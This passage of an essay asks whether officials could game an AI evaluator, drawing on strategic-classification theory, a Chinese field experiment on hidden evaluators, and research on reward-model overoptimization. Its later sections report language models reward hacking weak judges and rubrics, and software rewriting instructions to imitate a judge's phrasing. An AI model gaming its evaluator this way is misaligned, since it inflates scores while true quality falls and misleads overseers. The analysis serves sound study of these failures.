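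Even a very broad evaluator will miss something. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that if quality has more dimensions than an evaluation covers, an agent that responds to the evaluation will neglect the uncovered ones, to the principal's loss. Their preprint is about AI agents rather than officials, but the proof adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and should carry over. They present the result as showing that gaming is inevitable, and it does, but the resulting loss can be small. The proof doesn't fix the size of the loss, which in their model shrinks as the agent comes to care more about the principal's goal for its own sake. The result rules out the most optimistic claim, that broad evaluation would eliminate gaming, but leaves room for a large improvement over a growth target.

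### Improving the work or only the score

Computer scientists call a closely related problem strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as "approve" and "reject", and the classification is strategic when the people it sorts change their records in response. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the standard model in 2016, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) restates it. The model is a game in two moves. The evaluator publishes its rule, then each person sees the rule and decides whether to alter their record. Approval is worth 1 and rejection −1, and the model deducts more from a person's result the further they move their record. People will therefore accept a deduction of up to 2 to turn a rejection into an approval, and they choose the change with the smallest deduction that works.

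Suppose a province approves every county whose report scores at least 70 out of 100. Padding a report takes effort, and approval is worth enough to a county that it will add up to 20 points, but no more. Counties with honest scores between 50 and 70 will pad their reports to reach 70, and the province will approve many badly run counties. If the province understands this, it can raise the pass mark to 90. Only counties with honest scores of at least 70 will then reach it, so the province will again approve the right ones.

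Raising the bar is a real defence against padded reports, and it doesn't require judging more things. However, it makes most well-run counties waste effort padding their own reports just to stay where they were. It also relies on padding being equally hard for every county. A county with a talented report writer or a good language model gets past the higher bar, while an honest neighbour without one does not.

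In this model, a person's response never makes them any better. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes this as the classical assumption and relaxes it, as much recent work does. Researchers now distinguish between changes to both the record and the thing it stands for, and changes to the record alone. If Lin repairs a water main, complaints fall because the water is running, but they also fall if she asks the complaints desk to stop logging calls. An evaluator should want to encourage the repair, so a rule that no behaviour could affect would be a poor one, even though nobody could game it.

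In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when an evaluator can get people to improve instead of gaming. One of their illustrations is a restaurant on a review site, which can pay people to write good reviews or to check in at the door. The first trick raises only its review score and the second only its visit count, but better food raises both. A site that ranks restaurants on reviews and visits together therefore gives them more reason to cook well than a site that uses either alone.

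### What it takes to fake many records

The same reasoning makes the third premise exact. Suppose the province scores Lin on her annual report and on residents' complaints. An hour of repairs improves each score by 2 points. An hour spent rewriting the report improves her report score by 3, and an hour spent talking residents out of complaining improves her complaints score by 3.

If the province used either record alone, an hour of faking would earn Lin 3 points and an hour of repairs only 2. If it used both, she would need 40 minutes of faking on the report and another 40 on the complaints, or 80 minutes in all, to match an hour of repairs. Repairs would then be the faster way to a good verdict, although faking would still be the faster way to improve either record by itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same numbers for a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework.

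In general, the evaluator can choose weights that make real work the best choice if and only if a certain sum is at least 1. The sum adds up, across all the records, the points an hour of real work earns divided by the points an hour of faking earns. In this example that ratio is 2/3 for each record, so the sum is 4/3. If tricks earned 5 points an hour instead of 3, the sum would be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and Lin could earn the same points from 48 minutes of faking as from an hour of repairs. Adding a third record of the same kind would bring the sum to 1.2 and make repairs worthwhile again, and this effect is the best theoretical support for judging many things at once.

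The weights still have to be balanced. If points rise in proportion to effort, an hour of repairs earns Lin 2 points of the combined score however the province weights the two records. An hour of rewriting earns 3 points times the report's weight. That weight must stay between one third and two thirds, because above that range she gains more by rewriting the report than by making repairs, and below it she gains more by pressuring the residents. An evaluator that reads a dozen records but in practice judges by the report alone has gained very little.

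The calculation also assumes that each record must be faked separately. Suppose instead that Lin has a language model write a consistent set of reports, minutes and messages, and that an hour of this improves both records by 2.5 points. She can then replace an hour of repairs with 48 minutes of writing. If the same writing also covered ten more records, she would still need only 48 minutes. The evaluator's protection therefore depends on how many separate fakes an official would need, and a thick file from one office may need only one. A superior who controls several offices can also get around this protection by telling them all what to record. This is a realistic worry in China, where counties and cities share an interest in good figures.

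Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that once faking takes less effort in this sense, no evaluation rule can induce the real work, as long as a better record never lowers the score. An AI evaluator need not meet that condition. It could mark Lin down because a glowing report conflicts with bad water tests, roughly as a good auditor would. This would force her to fake both or neither. It would not help against fakes that agree with one another, because the evaluator would see the same file as if the work had been real.

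An evaluator can also be too suspicious, because honest files often contain contradictions. In Lin's earlier file, complaints rose because she had reopened 200 cases that her predecessor had wrongly closed. An evaluator that treats every mismatch as a sign of fraud would penalize her for that, and officials would soon learn to keep their records free of contradictions. Whether language models can tell innocent contradictions from signs of fraud has to be tested.

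### Having no formula to aim at

The fourth premise is appealing. Lin could work out from the published rubric in the previous section that a month of tidying her paperwork would raise her score more than spending the whole year's repair budget. She can't make that calculation under a holistic judgment. If she is cautious and doesn't know which of her tasks will count, she may do all of them reasonably well, which is what the province wants.

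But uncertainty doesn't always push people towards the right work. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models people who have only a rough idea of what a classifier rewards and want to be fairly sure of passing. They favour whatever they expect to matter a lot and feel certain about, which may not be what the principal would choose. Suppose Lin needs 3 more points. A new pumping station will certainly earn her 3. Fixing hidden leaks would earn 4 on average, but it might earn 8 or nothing, so she builds the pumping station. An official who can't tell what an AI rewards could fall back on growth and grand projects, because those have always counted.

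Officials can also learn a rule that is kept secret. Ghalme and colleagues cite German volunteers who pooled their data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. In their own model, people estimate a hidden rule from other people's results, then alter their records to satisfy the estimate. Small errors in the estimate can do great harm, because people change their records only enough to reach the pass mark they expect. If the true pass mark is 90 and counties believe it is 88, every county that pads its record to reach 88 fails, including the well-run ones. Hiding the rule can occasionally make the evaluator more accurate, but the researchers give conditions under which it reduces accuracy, and in experiments with loan data the loss was sometimes large. Applicants with few social connections suffered most, and their counterparts among officials would be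 those without contacts in the provincial capital.

An evaluator that keeps changing its rule can also make more mistakes if people can't see the current one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) analyses a case in which people respond to a weighted average of past rules instead. The longer their memory, the more mistakes the evaluator can make in the worst case. If each older rule counts for 90 per cent as much as the one after it, the worst-case number of mistakes can be about ten times what it would be if the rule were published. A typical province might do much better. But a province that replaced its language model every year would have a similar problem, because it would be judging officials by a new standard while they were still working to the previous one.

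A formula isn't necessarily the weak point either. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a simple weighted sum can induce any pattern of effort that can be induced by a rule under which better records never hurt. A province with the right records and weights could therefore publish them and still induce the effort it wanted. But to choose the weights, it would have to know how effort turns into results, which differs between a mountain county and a city. A model that reads each file might adjust for such differences where fixed weights could not, and that is a better argument for holistic judgment than the lack of a target.

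The fourth premise holds only while officials can't predict the verdict. That may not last long, because a language model is unusually easy to practice on. If Lin's bureau has access to the model that the province uses, she can give it ten versions of her annual report in an afternoon and submit the one it rates highest, which she could never have done with a party committee.

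## What human judgment of officials shows about pleasing the evaluator

Superiors have long judged officials without a fixed formula, which makes them the closest precedent for a holistic AI evaluator. Officials judged this way try to work well, but they also study what their superior likes, so a broad view and the lack of a formula are not enough to prevent gaming.

### The cost of having someone to please

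Influence activities are efforts to please the person doing the evaluating. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990), treat the resulting losses as a basic drawback of giving anyone discretion over other people. They use these "influence costs" to help explain why large firms don't absorb all the business that markets now handle. Subordinates spend time trying to sway decisions in their favour, and when they succeed, the organisation may make a worse decision. Measures to prevent this also do some harm. A ministry that promotes strictly by seniority, for instance, makes flattery pointless but promotes some mediocre people.

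Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, expect firms whose supervisors have favourites to tie pay less closely to performance and hand out rewards by bureaucratic procedures, even though the firms know these procedures are inefficient. This makes some of China's narrow metrics look better, since flattery can't change an official's age. The party no longer wants age and seniority alone to decide promotions. Relaxing such rules gives more weight to somebody's opinion, and officials then have more reason to try to influence it.

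### Why subordinates report what the superior already believes

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that an ordinary attempt to reward hard work can pressure subordinates to agree with their superior, even if the superior isn't vain. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss wants to know some number, and an employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss can check her report only against his own rougher estimate, so he rewards her for coming close to it.

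This works as long as she has no idea what his estimate is. Her best chance of matching it is then to measure the real thing carefully, because he is trying to estimate the same thing. Once she has some idea of what he thinks, she does better by moving her report towards it.

Suppose Lin, at the water bureau, has to report how much of her county's water leaks away. Her survey estimate is 30 per cent, with a typical error of 3 points. Her superior has his own hunch, with a typical error of 4 points. Lin has heard that his hunch is about 20 per cent, but this rumour has a typical error of 5 points. If no one has any other information, her survey predicts his hunch with a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, and the rumour predicts it with a variance of 5² = 25. The two predict his hunch equally well, so she reports the midpoint, 25 per cent.

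Some of that shift would be honest, because her superior's opinion is also evidence about the pipes. But if Lin wanted only to be accurate, she would give his opinion much less weight and report 28.2 per cent. Even if she dug up every pipe and knew the figure was 30, she would still report about 26. Her superior can't correct for this because he doesn't know what she has heard.

A bigger reward gives Lin more reason both to survey the pipes properly and to slant the result. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. Monitoring superiors' decisions isn't an easy solution either, since Prendergast and Topel warn that it can itself create yes-men.

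### An experiment with hidden evaluators

These are theoretical arguments, and influence activities are hard to study because people hide them. The best test comes from a Chinese programme that hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year, on two-year contracts, to work in rural townships as clerks, primary-school teachers and nurses. Most of them badly want a permanent civil service post afterwards. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on all 3,785 of the programme's graduates in two provinces, who worked in 788 townships.

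Numbers are a poor measure of how well these graduates work. Those who are teachers, for example, often teach art, music or the lowest grades, which have no school-wide exams. The government therefore relies on a supervisor's opinion. Each graduate has two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader of the same official rank. Both assign her work, but only one evaluates her, and she normally knows from the start which one it is.

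In September 2017, the researchers changed this arrangement:

- Under the **revealed** scheme, which covered two-thirds of the graduates, they drew one of the two supervisors by lot and told the graduate that he would be her evaluator.
- Under the **masked** scheme, which covered the rest, they told the graduate that they would draw the evaluator at the end of the cycle, so either supervisor might decide her future.

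The provincial governments confirmed the rules in stamped letters. The researchers didn't tell the supervisors which of them had been chosen as the evaluator. In June 2018, both supervisors rated each graduate from 1 to 7, and up to five colleagues did the same anonymously. The graduates knew that only the evaluator's opinion counted towards promotion, so they had little reason to try to please their colleagues.

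De Janvry and colleagues describe the graduate's choice with a small model, in which supervisor j's rating is

Yⱼ = αX + xⱼ + uⱼ

Here X is work that both supervisors can see and value, and α is the weight they give it. The term xⱼ is work that only supervisor j assigns or sees, and uⱼ is flattery and favours for him. The organisation benefits from X, x₁ and x₂ but not from u₁ or u₂. If the graduate knows that supervisor 1 will evaluate her, x₁ and u₁ count in full. If the two supervisors are equally likely to evaluate her, x₁ and u₁ count half as much, while X counts as much as before because either supervisor would credit it. Masking should therefore move effort towards X.

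### How much the known evaluator mattered

Because the researchers chose the evaluators at random, the two supervisors' ratings should have been the same on average if no graduate had tried to win favor with either one. Under the revealed scheme, evaluators rated the graduates 0.31 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the other supervisors did, while under the masked scheme there was no detectable gap.

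In *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, an earlier version of the paper, De Janvry, He et al. (2020) asked each graduate's colleagues which supervisor would rate the graduate higher. Nobody had told the colleagues who the evaluator was, but under the revealed scheme, they were 5.8 percentage points more likely to name a supervisor if he was the evaluator.

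Masking also improved most measures of the graduates' work:

| Measure | Effect of masking | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 5.23 |
| Colleagues placing her in the office's top 10 per cent | +7.7 points | 71 per cent |
| Colleagues calling her hardworking | +2.8 points | 43 per cent |
| Colleagues recommending a permanent post | +3.5 points | 87 per cent |
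| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.05, within chance | 5.19 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 5.11 |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan (2.3 per cent) | 2,104 yuan |

Colleagues rated generously. On average, 71 per cent placed the graduate in the top tenth of the office. This generosity applied to both schemes, so the differences between them are still informative. The gain in colleagues' ratings was about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The pay figure is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression. Basic pay was fixed, and bonuses rewarded things like attendance and overtime. Among 193 nurses, the gain was about 116 yuan a month, equal to the pay for nearly six extra night shifts, but that estimate is imprecise.

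About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study before the final survey, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs. Dropout was no higher under masking, and the results held after the usual corrections, though the pay estimates became noisier. The researchers also considered whether evaluators had become kinder after learning their role. Under the revealed scheme, 65.5 per cent of the supervisors didn't know whether they were the evaluator until after giving their ratings, and the gap was almost identical whether or not they had known.

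So holistic judgment by superiors did not escape gaming. But both schemes offered the same reward and relied on a superior's opinion, so the difference came from whether the graduates knew whom to please. The experiment had no group working under numerical targets, so it can't show whether a known superior is easier or harder to game than a growth figure.

Graduates whose evaluator rated them one point higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to get a permanent post, while the other supervisor's rating made no detectable difference. At that rate, the average edge of 0.31 points corresponds to an increase of only about 2 percentage points, in a sample where 45 per cent got a post. Graduates apparently changed how they worked for a fairly small average gain.

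### Useful work and flattery

Some of what the graduates did for their evaluators was real work. When a graduate knew that a given supervisor would evaluate her, she reported getting a larger share of her tasks from him, by 3 percentage points. She was also 7 points more likely to say that he had assigned her most important task, and she improved more in the areas he cared about. None of these patterns appeared when the evaluator's identity was masked. The graduates shifted their effort much as people do under a narrow metric, but towards one person's priorities instead of one number.

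Flattery is harder to measure. The paper mentions making tea for the evaluator, collecting his children from school and bribery, but the researchers couldn't observe such favours and take no strong position on how common they were. As indirect evidence, they found that fewer graduates under the masked scheme said handling their relationship with supervisors was the hardest part of the job. The difference was 3 percentage points, on an average of 15 per cent, and there was no similar change for relationships with colleagues.

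Better evidence comes from hometown ties, which matter in Chinese officialdom. Evaluators from the graduate's home county rated her 0.19 points higher than other evaluators did under the revealed scheme, but not under the masked one. A supervisor who simply favoured people from home would have done so under both schemes. The researchers infer that the shared origin made it easier for the graduate to win the evaluator over, and that she tried only when she knew his rating would count.

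The study couldn't measure flattery, so it's unclear how much of the improvement under masking came from a reduction in it. Colleagues may see more of the work that both supervisors value than of errands for one of them. If so, the ratings they give would rise even if the total amount of useful work stayed the same. The higher bonuses suggest that at least some of the improvement was real.

Careerists may also gain an advantage when officials know who evaluates them. In the 2020 version, the evaluator's edge was 0.56 points among graduates who said they would not sacrifice their careers for the public's welfare, and 0.26 among those who said they would. The first group had only 229 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

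### Which forms of influence would work on an AI

An AI evaluator can't enjoy a dinner or accept a bribe. It has no children for a subordinate to collect from school, no home county and no faction whose members expect jobs. Replacing the superior with a language model would therefore remove several channels of influence, including the one that hometown ties made easier.

The people who run the system still have all of these things. They write the instructions, choose which records go into Lin's file, and may have to sign her grade. A province might have a few dozen such people instead of thousands of superiors. They would be easier to supervise, but officials would have more to gain from winning the favor of any one of them.

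The experiment's clearest evidence concerns useful work directed at the evaluator, and officials could still direct such work at an AI. The AI assigns no tasks, but the file it judges from covers only some kinds of work. If Lin spends an afternoon settling a dispute between two villages over a well, the file includes it only if somebody writes it up. In the experiment's notation, x becomes work that shows up in the file and u becomes polishing the file. Officials would have reason to choose tasks that leave a good record, and He Lifeng already complains that some of them put their energy into the paper trail.

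A single model that judges everyone would also put the whole province under something like the revealed scheme. All officials would know their evaluator, and what it rated highly would stay the same until somebody replaced the model or its instructions. Human superiors, by contrast, move between posts. In the nine months between the surveys, job changes ended the working relationship between graduate and supervisors in 14.9 per cent of cases, and what those graduates had learned about pleasing a particular boss became much less useful. Lin could still use what she learns about pleasing the model in her next post.

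An official could also share what she learned about how an AI model rates conduct. In the experiment, 83.9 per cent of the work units had only one of these graduates, so what one of them learned about a supervisor was useful to few others on the programme. If it took 200 hours to work out what a province-wide model rates highly, 5,000 officials could split the work at 2.4 minutes each, or pay a consultant to do it.

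The yes-man problem might also get worse. Lin had only a rumour about her superior's hunch, but she could ask a copy of the model to estimate leakage in a county like hers. Suppose the evaluator's own estimate is again 20 per cent, and the copy lets her predict it with a typical error of 1 point. If the evaluator is otherwise like her superior and rewards her for agreeing with it, the best figure for her to report falls from 25 per cent to 20.4. A language model may not reward agreement in this way, and a province would have to test whether it does. Metering the water that enters and leaves the pipes would remove the problem, because the evaluator could then check Lin's figure against the meter readings instead of its own estimate.

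### Whether an AI's tastes are harder to learn

Defenders of AI evaluation can reply that knowing who the evaluator is doesn't help much unless one also knows what it rates highly. The graduates worked with their supervisors for months, so they could see what annoyed each supervisor, and could ask. An AI evaluator that issues one grade a year gives an official very little evidence of what it rates highly, and the grade may depend on hundreds of small features of a file that nobody can sum up in a simple rule. If the province kept the model and its instructions secret, Lin might know less about how to please it than about how to please any boss she has had.

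That secrecy would be difficult to keep in China if current trends continue. Counties are supposed to use the same models as the governments above them, so Lin's staff could practise on a model similar to the evaluator even without knowing its exact instructions. A province could also hide which of several models will do the grading, as the masked scheme hid the supervisor, but the models may give high scores to the same things.

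The other reply, which I find more persuasive, is that an AI might be a better judge. De Janvry and colleagues note that masking may not help if one supervisor is systematically better at observing performance and the organisation can identify him and commit to using him. The 2020 version found some support for this, since masking helped less when the two supervisors differed more in how well they knew the graduate's work. In the model, a high α makes common work a better way to earn a good rating, whatever the evaluator's other tastes. An AI that could see whether the water is running might therefore give Lin better incentives than a less well-informed superior would, even if Lin knew that the AI favoured tidy prose.

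The experiment's numbers can't be applied directly to someone like Lin, whether her evaluator is human or AI. The graduates averaged about 25 years old, and one person's opinion could decide their careers. A committee evaluates a leading cadre using interviews and rating forms from colleagues, so she has more people to please and may gain less from pleasing any one of them.

A similar experiment could compare the two kinds of evaluator. A province would randomly choose half of a group of officials and tell them that the model will set their grade, and tell the rest that their superior will. The model and the superior would then both rate every official. For each evaluator, the province would measure how much higher the average rating was for officials who expected that evaluator to decide than for the others. A smaller gap for the model would suggest that it is harder to please.

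The edges alone wouldn't settle the matter, because officials might get better ratings from the model by doing better work. The province would also need independent evidence, such as outside water tests, of which half of the group had served the public better. It would have to run the comparison for several years and let only some of the officials practise on the model. If the model's edge grew from year to year while the water got no better, and grew fastest among those who could practise, then officials could learn what the model rewards after all.

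## What overoptimized reward models show and whether it applies to officials

Machine-learning researchers often run a similar experiment with language models in place of the officials. One model writes answers, another grades them, and the researchers train the first to get higher grades. When they check the answers, they usually find that quality improves up to a point, after which it can fall while the grades keep rising. This is overoptimization, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where further gains in it lower the true objective.

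### How a reward model works

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a model to recognise one. They show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. After thousands of these comparisons, they train a reward model, a language model altered to produce a single score instead of text, to predict the choices. The usual rule for turning scores into predictions is:

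P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean even odds. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that people will prefer A is 73 per cent, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95 per cent.

Developers can use the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model after each of many batches of answers, making it more likely to produce the kind that scored well.

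A reward model is a simple kind of holistic evaluator because it gives a whole answer a single score. It is also a hard test of the idea that people can't aim at an unpublished target. Even its developers can't list everything it rewards, but a model trained against it learns what scores well by trial and error.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

To see overoptimization happen, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a model stand in for the people:

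1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and treated its scores as the truth. This was their gold standard.
2. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers with the better one of each pair.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate those labels. These were the proxies.
4. They optimized a language model's answers against one proxy at a time, and looked up the gold score of the answers as they went along.

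The gold score was not used in the optimization, so it showed whether the proxy's rising score reflected real improvement. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell.

The experiment measures the errors that come from replacing a gold standard with an imitation. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it doesn't measure the gap between the gold standard and what people want. In government, it isn't obvious who could supply the gold standard.

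### The formulas and a worked case

Gao and colleagues needed a way to express how much optimization had taken place. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For each answer that the optimized model might give, one asks how many times likelier that answer has become, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. The formulas use the square root of this number, d:

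- **Picking the best of n:** true quality = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** true quality = d(α − β log d)

True quality is the gold score, with the model's ordinary answers set to zero. Roughly, α is how much the first bit of optimization improves quality, and β is how fast that benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. All logarithms are natural.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is simply log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can work out what any number of candidates would do. Take the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

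| Candidates (n) | Distance (d) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

True quality peaks at d = α/2β = 2, which means picking the best of about 147 candidates. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, true quality has fallen to 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75. The proxy's score for the winner keeps rising throughout the table, because a larger pool can only raise the top score.

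Choosing the evaluator's top-rated candidate from ten already achieves 83 per cent of the best possible gain. Choosing from 22,000, far past the peak, still gives a much better result than picking at random, and the evaluator would become useless only at 24 million. So the finding implies a turning point, and an evaluator can be well worth using before it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it on as many as 60,000. They warn against using distance alone to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. With the same α and β, the reinforcement-learning formula would put the peak at a distance of about 20 instead of 2, but reinforcement learning also travels much farther for the same improvement. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores.

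### Why quality rises and then falls

Random error in the evaluator can't explain the fall. Suppose that in M = Q + G, G is pure luck, unrelated to real quality Q, and has half the variance of Q. If both follow a bell curve, someone who scores 3 points above average is, on average, 2 points above average in real quality, because Q accounts for two thirds of the variance in scores. Luck makes the winner look better than they are, but people with higher scores are still better on average.

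Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Among the answers used for training, longer ones may always be better, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any of those, and the extra length no longer helps. Similarly, the detailed county reports in the earlier example were a good sign only until every county sent one in.

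*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a model judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, and describes gaming as optimization that increasingly raises the score through bias while true quality stays the same or falls. A judge's bias towards, say, long answers may be too small to notice in an ordinary test, but a model still learns to exploit it in training because it gives long answers the same small advantage every time.

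### Larger evaluators and more data

In the 2022 experiment, larger proxies had a smaller β, so true quality peaked later and higher. In the worked case, a better evaluator that halved β to 0.125 and left α unchanged would double the best possible quality, from 1 to 2, and move the peak from 147 candidates to 24 million.

More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But its quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

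Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since worked out how data and optimization limit each other. With c comparisons, the best attainable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log c, d²)

Beyond a certain distance, adding optimization or comparisons helps only if both are added. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log c, where c is the number of comparisons, that 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent.

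The formula fitted the results very well, but for the smallest proxies log c without the square root fitted about as well. The strongly diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact curve. The pattern also held with noisy labels, even when a third of them differed from the gold standard's real ranking. That is encouraging for a province whose inspectors sometimes disagree, but Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences.

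Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on writing summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found the same rise and fall in quality. Models allowed to move far from their starting point often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Larger models were less prone to the problem, and smaller ones relied more on simple features such as length.

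### Training against language models as judges

A province would probably instruct a general language model rather than train a reward model from scratch. Several experiments from 2026 are closer to this setup because they train one language model against another's verdicts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model to answer medical questions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge from another company grade answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

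The stronger judge could also be wrong. But if one judge were stricter than the other by a fixed amount, their scores would still move in the same direction. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the scores having moved apart, and don't interpret the size of the gap.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared training against a weak judge with training against a strong one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They regularly checked the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit, and measured the share for which a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected that credit. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training against the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent against the strong one.

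Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of the medical rubric items and the strong judge on 92 per cent; in science, the figures were 76 and 92 per cent. Over all the training runs, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. An ordinary accuracy test therefore identified the better judge, but greatly understated how much better it would be when a model was trained against it. With only two judges compared, one can't say how general this is. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of creative writing, also warns that accuracy on a fixed test can level off while the judge's score and real quality continue to diverge.

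Both of Mahmoud and colleagues' judges made mostly the same kinds of mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports the related problem that a judge may still give credit after someone has deleted the passage that earned it. An evaluator with this weakness could praise Lin's maintenance work even if her file contained no maintenance records.

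Judges that reason before giving a verdict seem harder to game. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small judges that didn't reason ended up with very low gold scores. With reasoning judges of the same size, the models' scores peaked higher and still declined afterwards, but by less. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges without special training for the task were easy to exploit even on maths problems, where answers are clearly right or wrong. The answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions.

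### A rubric that rewards the wrong thing

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse work. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers their medical model gave before and after they trained it against the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the post-training answers on 85.8 per cent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the pre-training answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged without a rubric.

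Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This was probably because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and only about 9 per cent to things it should avoid or get right. It is easy to list what a good answer or an official's annual report should mention, but much harder to list every way it can mislead.

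This comparison shows that holistic judges can notice damage that a rubric misses. It doesn't establish that holistic judgment is better overall, because the model had trained against the rubric and never against the holistic judges. In the 2022 experiment, the proxy gave one overall score without a rubric, and optimization exploited that too. A fair comparison would train one model against each kind of judge for the same amount of time and have people grade the results.

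### Promotion as picking the best of n

A promotion contest works much like best-of-n sampling. The evaluator scores everyone in line for a post, and the province appoints whoever scores highest. This can go wrong even if nobody cheats. If the evaluator overrates a certain style of report, some officials will happen to write that way, and one of them becomes more likely to win as the number of candidates grows.

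In the worked case, the winner of a contest among 20 officials would have a true quality of 0.92, still on the rising part of the curve. But an official who reaches a high post has usually won several contests. Suppose the same evaluator picks the highest-rated of 20 at every level and never changes its rating of anyone. After three levels, the winner is the highest-rated of 8,000 and has a true quality of 0.83. After five levels, the winner is the highest-rated of 3.2 million, and true quality falls to 0.24. The same evaluator could therefore choose bureau heads well but top officials badly.

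Nobody knows α or β for officials, so these figures only illustrate how repeated selection adds up. The real effect should also be smaller, because each new post produces new evidence and the ratings will change.

### Rehearsing drafts as training

When Lin has the province's model score ten drafts of her report and submits the one with the highest score, she is using best-of-n sampling with n = 10. If a language model wrote the drafts, she could easily try 1,000. If she then asked it for variations on the top draft, scored those, and kept repeating these steps, the process would start to resemble training.

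This kind of revision can game an evaluator without anyone retraining a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes cases from working systems in which software kept rewriting a model's instructions to raise the model's score from a model judge. One result was output that imitated the judge's phrasing. The paper also cites earlier work in which a model repeatedly revised its drafts using an evaluator's feedback and began gaming the evaluator without being told to.

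However, a chatbot's answer is the product itself, so the early stages of optimization give the user something better, whereas Lin's report only describes her work. A clearer report may help the province a little, but more drafts don't get pipes repaired. The benefit to the province will therefore rise only slightly before it falls when officials optimize their reports, but it could rise a lot when they change how they run their bureaus. Unfortunately, officials can test a draft in seconds, while testing a change in how they run a bureau takes a year.

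### Few scores, but people who can reason

Officials get far less feedback than a model in training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, quality peaked after about 240 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to every question it was working on. Lin gets one grade a year, or perhaps 30 in her career. If officials learned only from their own grades, they might never reach the point where quality starts to fall.

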